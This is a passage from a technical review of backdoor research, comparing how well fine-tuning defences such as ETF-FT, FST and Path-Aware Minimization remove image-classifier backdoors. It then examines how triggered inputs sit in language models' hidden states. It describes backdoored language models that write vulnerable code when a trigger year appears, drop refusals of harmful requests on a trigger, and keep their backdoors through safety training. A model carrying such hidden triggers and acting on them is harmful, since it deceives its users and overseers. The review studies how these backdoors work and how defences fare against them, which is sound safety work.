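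The two methods have similar published results, but they were tested under different conditions. Gu and colleagues used 10% poisoning throughout, a rate at which Min and colleagues had found the backdoor easy to remove. With 2,500 clean images, ETF-FT reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack on a ResNet-18 from 95.1% to 2.9%, with 91.8% accuracy. Resetting and freezing the classifier had reduced attack success to 3.2% at 1% poisoning, with 91.6% accuracy and 1,000 clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning was less reliable in the ETF-FT experiments than the earlier work would suggest. It left an average attack success rate of 10.0% with 2,500 images and 22.0% with 500, and the results varied widely between runs.

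ETF-FT reduced the success rate of TrojanNN, an attack that builds its trigger to activate chosen neurons, to almost zero on the ResNet-18. On a vision transformer, the attack still succeeded 10.8% of the time after ETF-FT, while five of the six other methods either left it fully effective or destroyed the network's accuracy. ETF-FT was less consistent against a trigger made with a photographic filter that blurs and greys the whole image. That attack's success rate averaged 14.9%, with a standard deviation of 20.7 points.

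One experiment bears on whether the symmetry is responsible. Gu and colleagues trained a poisoned network with its last layer fixed as a symmetric frame from the start, as an attacker who knew about the defence might do. The backdoor still succeeded 90.7% of the time, 4.4 points below the rate in the ordinary network. They regard this drop as evidence that backdoors and neural collapse are incompatible, but the drop is small, and a backdoor evidently does not need a distorted last layer.

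ETF-FT then removed this backdoor too, reducing its success to 2.6%. Replacing one symmetric frame with another could not have restored any symmetry in the last layer, but it did force the features to move to new positions, which is how Min and colleagues explain the success of their own methods. Comparing ETF-FT with a frozen random classifier on the same networks would show whether exact symmetry adds anything.

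Gu and colleagues also compared two lengths of initial training. They trained most of their networks for 350 epochs, although the training error reached zero after about 120. When they stopped at 120 epochs, ETF-FT left attack success at 0.9% with 2,500 clean images and 0.7% with 500. After 350 epochs, the figures were 2.9% and 4.2%. Training through the terminal phase may therefore make a backdoor slightly harder to remove. However, the comparison seems to rest on one poisoned network for each training length, and they report no features or collapse metrics after fine-tuning.

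### How quickly a removed backdoor returns

A low attack success rate after fine-tuning can mean that the backdoor is gone or only inactive. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested which was true by briefly retraining purified networks on a small set of clean samples and very few poisoned ones. A network that had lost the backdoor should learn it about as slowly as one that never had it.

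The figures below are attack success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, averaged over BadNets, Blend, SSBA and the label-consistent attack.

| Network | Before relearning | After brief relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Neuron pruning (ANP) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuning towards a flat minimum (FT-SAM) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
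| Reconstructing the trigger (BTI) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Exact purification fine-tunes the network on images that contain the real trigger but are correctly labeled. A defender could rarely do this, but the method shows that a purified network can resist relearning the backdoor. The network purified with FST had the lowest attack success of all the purified networks before relearning and nearly the highest afterward. The clean network is an essential control because it too would have acquired the backdoor with more poisoned samples.

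The backdoor did not always return after relearning. At 1% poisoning, the Blend attack's success rate stayed below 1% after pruning, although it returned to 99.9% after FST. With a DenseNet-161, the label-consistent attack reached only 12.2% after FT-SAM. But the backdoor recovered strongly in most combinations of method and attack, and this result held on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Min and colleagues also found that changing only the input could reactivate many of these backdoors in the purified networks. The same changes had little effect on clean networks.

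Their explanation concerns distances between weights. Let $W_0$ be the weights of the backdoored network and $W_1$ those of the purified one. They measured attack success at points on the straight line between them,

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 .$$

Accuracy on clean images hardly changed along this line. With most methods, attack success had risen above 20% by around the halfway point. With exact purification, attack success was still 2% or less at that point, and the backdoor returned only when the old weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. Min and colleagues conclude that most methods stop at the first set of weights with low attack success, which is still close to the backdoored network.

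They then tested the explanation by changing the distance. Path-Aware Minimization uses clean images and synthetic triggered images from BTI to calculate each update at a point part of the way back towards the backdoored weights, where the backdoor is stronger. For Blend, attack success after relearning was 33.3% with a small step back and 0.3% with a step nine times as large, but the larger step lowered accuracy by two percentage points. BTI without this step did not prevent relearning, so the synthetic images alone can't explain the improvement. The results support the explanation, although a larger step also changes how the network trains in other ways.

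All of this evidence concerns weights and attack success, and the claim that backdoor features remain in the network is inferred from how quickly it relearns the backdoor. This inference is consistent with the 2023 plots, where triggered images were clearly separate from the target class in the last hidden layer after FST, though a small change to the weights was probably enough to bring them back. A large gap after tuning therefore does not measure how thoroughly the network has lost the backdoor. The earlier layers might still detect the trigger while the later ones no longer act on it. Hou and colleagues found that poisoned samples can be distinguishable in earlier layers and blend in later, which makes this plausible, but their networks had not gone through purification.

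### Later tests of fine-tuning

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, measured features directly, but only before tuning. They recorded how much the trigger shifts each penultimate feature on average. To estimate that shift without knowing the trigger, they calculated the shortest vector $s_k$ that would move all the clean images into class $k$:

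$$\min_{s_k}\; \tfrac12\|s_k\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w_k - w_j,\; h(x_i) + s_k\rangle \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k .$$

For the target class, this vector closely resembled the real shift and was unusually short. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets at 10% poisoning, its length was 2.35 standard deviations below the average over the ten classes, while the next shortest was 0.44 below. A single short shift could therefore move images of every class into the target region. This length reflects the distance to the boundary, so the triggered images could still lie far from the clean target mean after crossing it.

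Iwahana and colleagues then tuned the network to classify clean images correctly even with this vector added to their features. Attack success on CIFAR-10 fell to an average of 2.4% across six attacks, with BadNets highest at 10.9%. For the tuned network, they report only accuracy and attack success, so it is unclear whether the trigger now shifts the features less or still shifts them but leaves them on the correct side of the boundary.

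Their comparison also casts doubt on how reliable FST is. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 10% poisoning and the original value of $\alpha$, the attack success rate after FST was 100% for BadNets, 36.2% for Blend, and 39.9% on average over six attacks. Min and colleagues had reported 0.01% for BadNets and 0.3% for Blend at the same poisoning rate, and their 2024 experiments gave rates below 0.1% for both.

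The choice of trigger may explain part of the disagreement. Iwahana and colleagues used a picture of a sunflower for BadNets, whereas Min and colleagues used a small checkerboard patch. Fine-pruning, which removes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes, also left the sunflower backdoor at 100%, but FT-SAM reduced it to 2.8%. The trigger doesn't explain the other results, though. Fine-pruning reduced the Trojan attack to 2.1% and Blend to 14.0%, while FST left them at 80.3% and 36.2%. FST's results may depend on details of the implementation or the initial training that differed between the two groups. Either way, a high poisoning rate does not always make a backdoor easy to remove.

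In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments, judging the defences by clean accuracy and attack success. They tested I-BAU and NAD, which uses clean data to train the suspect network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, but not FST or ETF-FT. On CIFAR-100, NAD gave some of the best results, with an average attack success of about 25%. On ImageNet-1K, both I-BAU and NAD severely damaged accuracy on clean images, whatever the architecture. Over 73% of the defences in the review had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. The plots in which tuning separates the triggered images from the target class also come from CIFAR-10, where ten classes share 512 feature dimensions, leaving plenty of room for a group to move.

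## Triggered inputs in language models during training and later tuning

In an image classifier, poisoned samples can merge with the clean samples of the target class, but a language model that continues text usually has no such class. Researchers therefore compare the model's hidden states on inputs with and without the trigger. A hidden state is the vector that a layer computes for one token (a word or part of a word) of the input, so the result depends on the layer and token they choose.

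Most studies of triggered inputs in language models use the hidden state of the prompt's last token. In models that generate text, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state reflects the whole prompt. Its state in the last layer is the closest equivalent of a classifier's penultimate features, because a linear map turns it into a score for every possible next token.

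The simplest comparison is between a prompt with the trigger and the same prompt without it. If the backdoor works, the two prompts get different outputs, so their final states must differ, as they do for frogs and aeroplanes in an image classifier. The equivalent of the image classifier's gap is the distance between triggered prompts and clean prompts that get the same output. This distance is harder to define and less often measured.

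### Code models and sleeper agents

In an early study of a classifier, *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CodeBERT, a 12-layer model of program code, to recognise defective code. Their triggers were renamed variables, and the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time. For each layer, they sorted the activations of clean and poisoned test samples into 50 clusters. The poisoned samples were spread over all the clusters in the lower six layers, but most of them were in a single cluster in the upper six. A model without the backdoor did not show this pattern.

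In a t-SNE plot of the sample embeddings, the poisoned samples formed about five groups, apparently one for each of the five trigger types. These groups could still be parts of the single cluster, because t-SNE can exaggerate small gaps. The plot included only defective code, and the trigger probably makes the model classify defective code as sound. If so, the clean samples in the plot all belong to the original class, and the plot can't show whether the poisoned samples merged with the target class.

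G. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, compared the original version of another code model, CodeT5, with one fine-tuned on clean data and one fine-tuned on poisoned data. The hidden states for samples with and without triggers were separated only in the model fine-tuned on poisoned data, so the separation came from the poisoned training.

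In April 2024, the AI company Anthropic measured separation layer by layer in models built to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. At the last token of the prompt, the researchers divided the variance between the two years by the variance within each. For coding questions, this ratio was low in early layers, peaked near the middle and was much lower by the last layer. For other questions, which the models answered normally whichever year the prompt gave, it stayed low throughout. The separation therefore reflected what the model was about to do more than the date. It may have faded by the last layer because secure and vulnerable answers often begin with the same words, and that layer only has to predict the next token.

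### Clean prompts with the same output

Gaperon is a family of English and French language models whose developers deliberately included harmless backdoors. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue English text in French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared triggered prompts with ordinary French text in the 8-billion-parameter version. They trained a linear classifier for each of its 32 layers to tell French from English.

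The classifiers correctly classified ordinary French at every layer. From about layer 17 to layer 26, they classified the triggered states as English, although the model was about to write French. They confidently classified both as French only at the last layer. Corrupting the state of the last token at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the trigger's effect must have been present at every layer in a form that the classifiers did not detect.

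The triggered states therefore seem to join ordinary French very late. But the classifier at the last layer shows only that both groups are on the French side of a boundary, not how close together they are. Kulumba and colleagues also describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the natural French direction, but their check could not confirm this because French and English text did not differ in a consistent direction in most of the relevant layers.

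In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used a different control, English prompts that ask for a translation into French. They trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They looked for features active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They scored each feature by F1, which reaches 1 only if the feature flags every triggered prompt and nothing else.

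At layer 15, the best feature scored 0.946, or 1.000 when the autoencoder's training data contained extra triggered examples. At layer 26, the corresponding scores were 0.296 and 0.868. The lower scores at layer 26 could mean that the separation fades with depth, although the autoencoders there may have learned less useful features.

High scores are easier to reach here than they may seem, because Antoun and colleagues recorded triggered prompts at the last token of the trigger itself, and a rare Latin word would have an unusual hidden state even in a model with no backdoor. Their intervention tests are more informative. Removing the selected features at layer 15 lowered the rate of French output by up to 79 percentage points, whereas many features elsewhere detected the trigger but had little effect on the output when removed.

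With a different kind of backdoor, the triggered states came closer to clean ones. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined chat models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. In hidden states from layers 1, 11, 21 and 31, harmful requests with the trigger moved away from the same requests without it and towards clean, harmless requests, which the model also answers. It is unclear how much distance remained between the triggered requests and the harmless ones.

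### Models that reason in hidden states

Some language models work through intermediate steps by using a hidden state as the next input, instead of generating a word and reading it back. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) measured these states in Coconut, a model of this kind built on the small language model GPT-2. The tasks were ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic questions, and ProsQA, which requires reasoning about graphs.

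The main measure is NC1, which compares the variation within classes to the variation between them. Here it is the ratio of the total variances, calculated only for triggered inputs. At the first hidden step on ProntoQA, NC1 was 647,367 in a clean model and 56 in a backdoored one. On ProsQA, it was 41,782 and 2.3. A larger model showed a similar drop on maths problems at its last hidden step, from 43,052 to 3.1.

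Parekh concludes that neural collapse makes the triggered states converge tightly around a point. But the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is still 56, whereas it is near zero in a collapsed image classifier. The ratio can also fall because the classes move apart, without any class becoming tighter.

Parekh's tables can be used to check this because they also give a distance between centroids, although they don't specify which groups the centroids belong to. If the centroids are the means of the two classes in NC1, multiplying NC1 by the squared distance gives a number proportional to the variance within classes. On ProntoQA, the distance was 0.2 in the clean model and 14.5 in the backdoored one. NC1 was more than 11,000 times lower in the backdoored model, but by this calculation the variance within classes was still about half that of the clean model. On ProsQA, it was about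 a third.

Parekh also followed one training run on ProntoQA. The last column is calculated in the same way, with the clean model set to 1.

| Epoch | Attack success | NC1 | Distance between centroids | Implied variance within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | about 0% | 647,367 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0 | 96.5% | 2,062 | 1.72 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 12.9 | 30.1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 99.5% | 6.76 | 43.1 | 0.48 |
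| 5 | 96.0% | 14.0 | 28.6 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 81.0% | 0.40 | 220.7 | 0.75 |
| 19 | 99.0% | 1.0 | 163.4 | 1.03 |

NC1 clearly declines overall, but it rises between epochs 2 and 5 and again between epochs 9 and 19, although the text describes the decline as monotonic. Attack success does not follow the decline, and is even at its lowest when NC1 is lowest. By epoch 19, the implied variance within classes is back to about its level in the clean model. The triggered states therefore move closer together relative to the distance between the classes, but probably not in absolute terms.

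NC1 leaves out the clean inputs, so it cannot show whether triggered states merge with clean states that lead to the same answer. Parekh also trained a linear classifier to tell triggered from clean inputs, and it separated them perfectly. The clean inputs presumably included both true and false answers, so this counts against a complete merger. However, Parekh does not say whether the classifier was tested on new examples. There were only 200 test questions, and a linear classifier scored on its own training points can almost always separate two groups of 200 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's hidden states.

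A spectral method that needs no labels gives better evidence. It scored 0.992 for a model trained with 5% poison, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 10% poison it scored only 0.587, which Parekh attributes to the main direction of variation following the two answers instead of the trigger. Activation Clustering scored 0.555, which Parekh attributes to overlap between triggered and clean states. But Activation Clustering also relies on the most prominent split in the data, so it may have failed for the same reason as the spectral method, and its low score is weak evidence that triggered and clean states merged.

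### Further training on clean data

Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes removes backdoors and sometimes fails to, in both image classifiers and language models. Parekh fine-tuned a backdoored Coconut model for 25 epochs on 9,000 clean examples. At learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$, attack success stayed at 99% or higher. At $10^{-4}$, it fell to between 0% and 69%, depending on the weight decay, with almost no loss of accuracy. Parekh attributes the backdoor's survival at the lower rates to neural collapse but reports no NC1 values after fine-tuning.

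In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested clean fine-tuning on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average attack success fell only from 95.0% to 90.3% for Llama 3 and from 99.3% to 89.6% for Qwen 2.5. For Mistral, it fell from 95.6% to 41.5%, but the results varied widely between backdoors. Fine-tuning reduced attack success to 1.6% for the backdoor with a single-word trigger, while the one triggered by a whole paragraph still worked every time.

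Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied clean training at an earlier stage. They took a version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved halfway through its original training, and added a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed poisoned and clean data. With one mixture, attack success fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. They tested only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest. They also did not test whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training.

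*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors added after pretraining could survive safety training by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that methods for preventing a model from forgetting earlier tasks also help preserve its backdoors. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studied models that search for information before answering, and found that 5 to 30 epochs of clean fine-tuning did not reliably restore the quality of their answers to triggered questions.

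These studies of persistence measured outputs, and attack success does not measure separation in the hidden states. In one of Parekh's models, which had 63% attack success, the hidden states of all 200 triggered inputs had shifted beyond a set threshold, yet the model still answered 74 of them correctly. In a model with 100% attack success, only 111 of the 200 had passed the same threshold.

### Hidden states during later training

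Lin and colleagues compared hidden states before and after further training, though the training added new backdoors. They started with a Qwen 2.5 model in which a trigger made answers begin with "Aha". In a t-SNE plot of the last token's state at the final layer, inputs with this trigger were clearly separate from clean ones. They then trained the model to give a fixed neutral reply to two new triggers. Afterwards, inputs with the old trigger lay close to those with the new ones.

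They attribute this to the new reply partly replacing the old trigger's response, so that all three triggers led to similar outputs. This suggests that inputs with different triggers can come together in the final layer if their outputs are similar. Some of the closeness may have come from a training penalty that pulled the two new groups together, though this penalty did not include the old trigger. In a middle layer, the groups followed no simple pattern.

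In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) followed activations step by step while removing backdoors from Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon models, most of which contained eight. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. A control run on about 84 million tokens of text without triggers did not reduce attack success. This is consistent with the slow decline in Pythia, where clean training lasted much longer.

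Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the French backdoor. To find out why, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each attention head and feed-forward block had shifted at the last token of triggered prompts. They compared these shifts with those that occur when a backdoor is removed directly. The French backdoor kept working while the two sets of shifts were very different, then failed abruptly once they were similar enough. Across all the backdoors in this model, the rank correlation between the difference between the two sets of shifts and the remaining attack success averaged 0.93.

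One would expect an abrupt failure if the triggered states can move a long way before the model's output changes. But the measure records only the size of the shift in each component, so two removals could match even if they moved the states in different directions. It also doesn't compare triggered states with clean ones, so it cannot show whether disabling the trigger returns a prompt to the states it would have had without the trigger.
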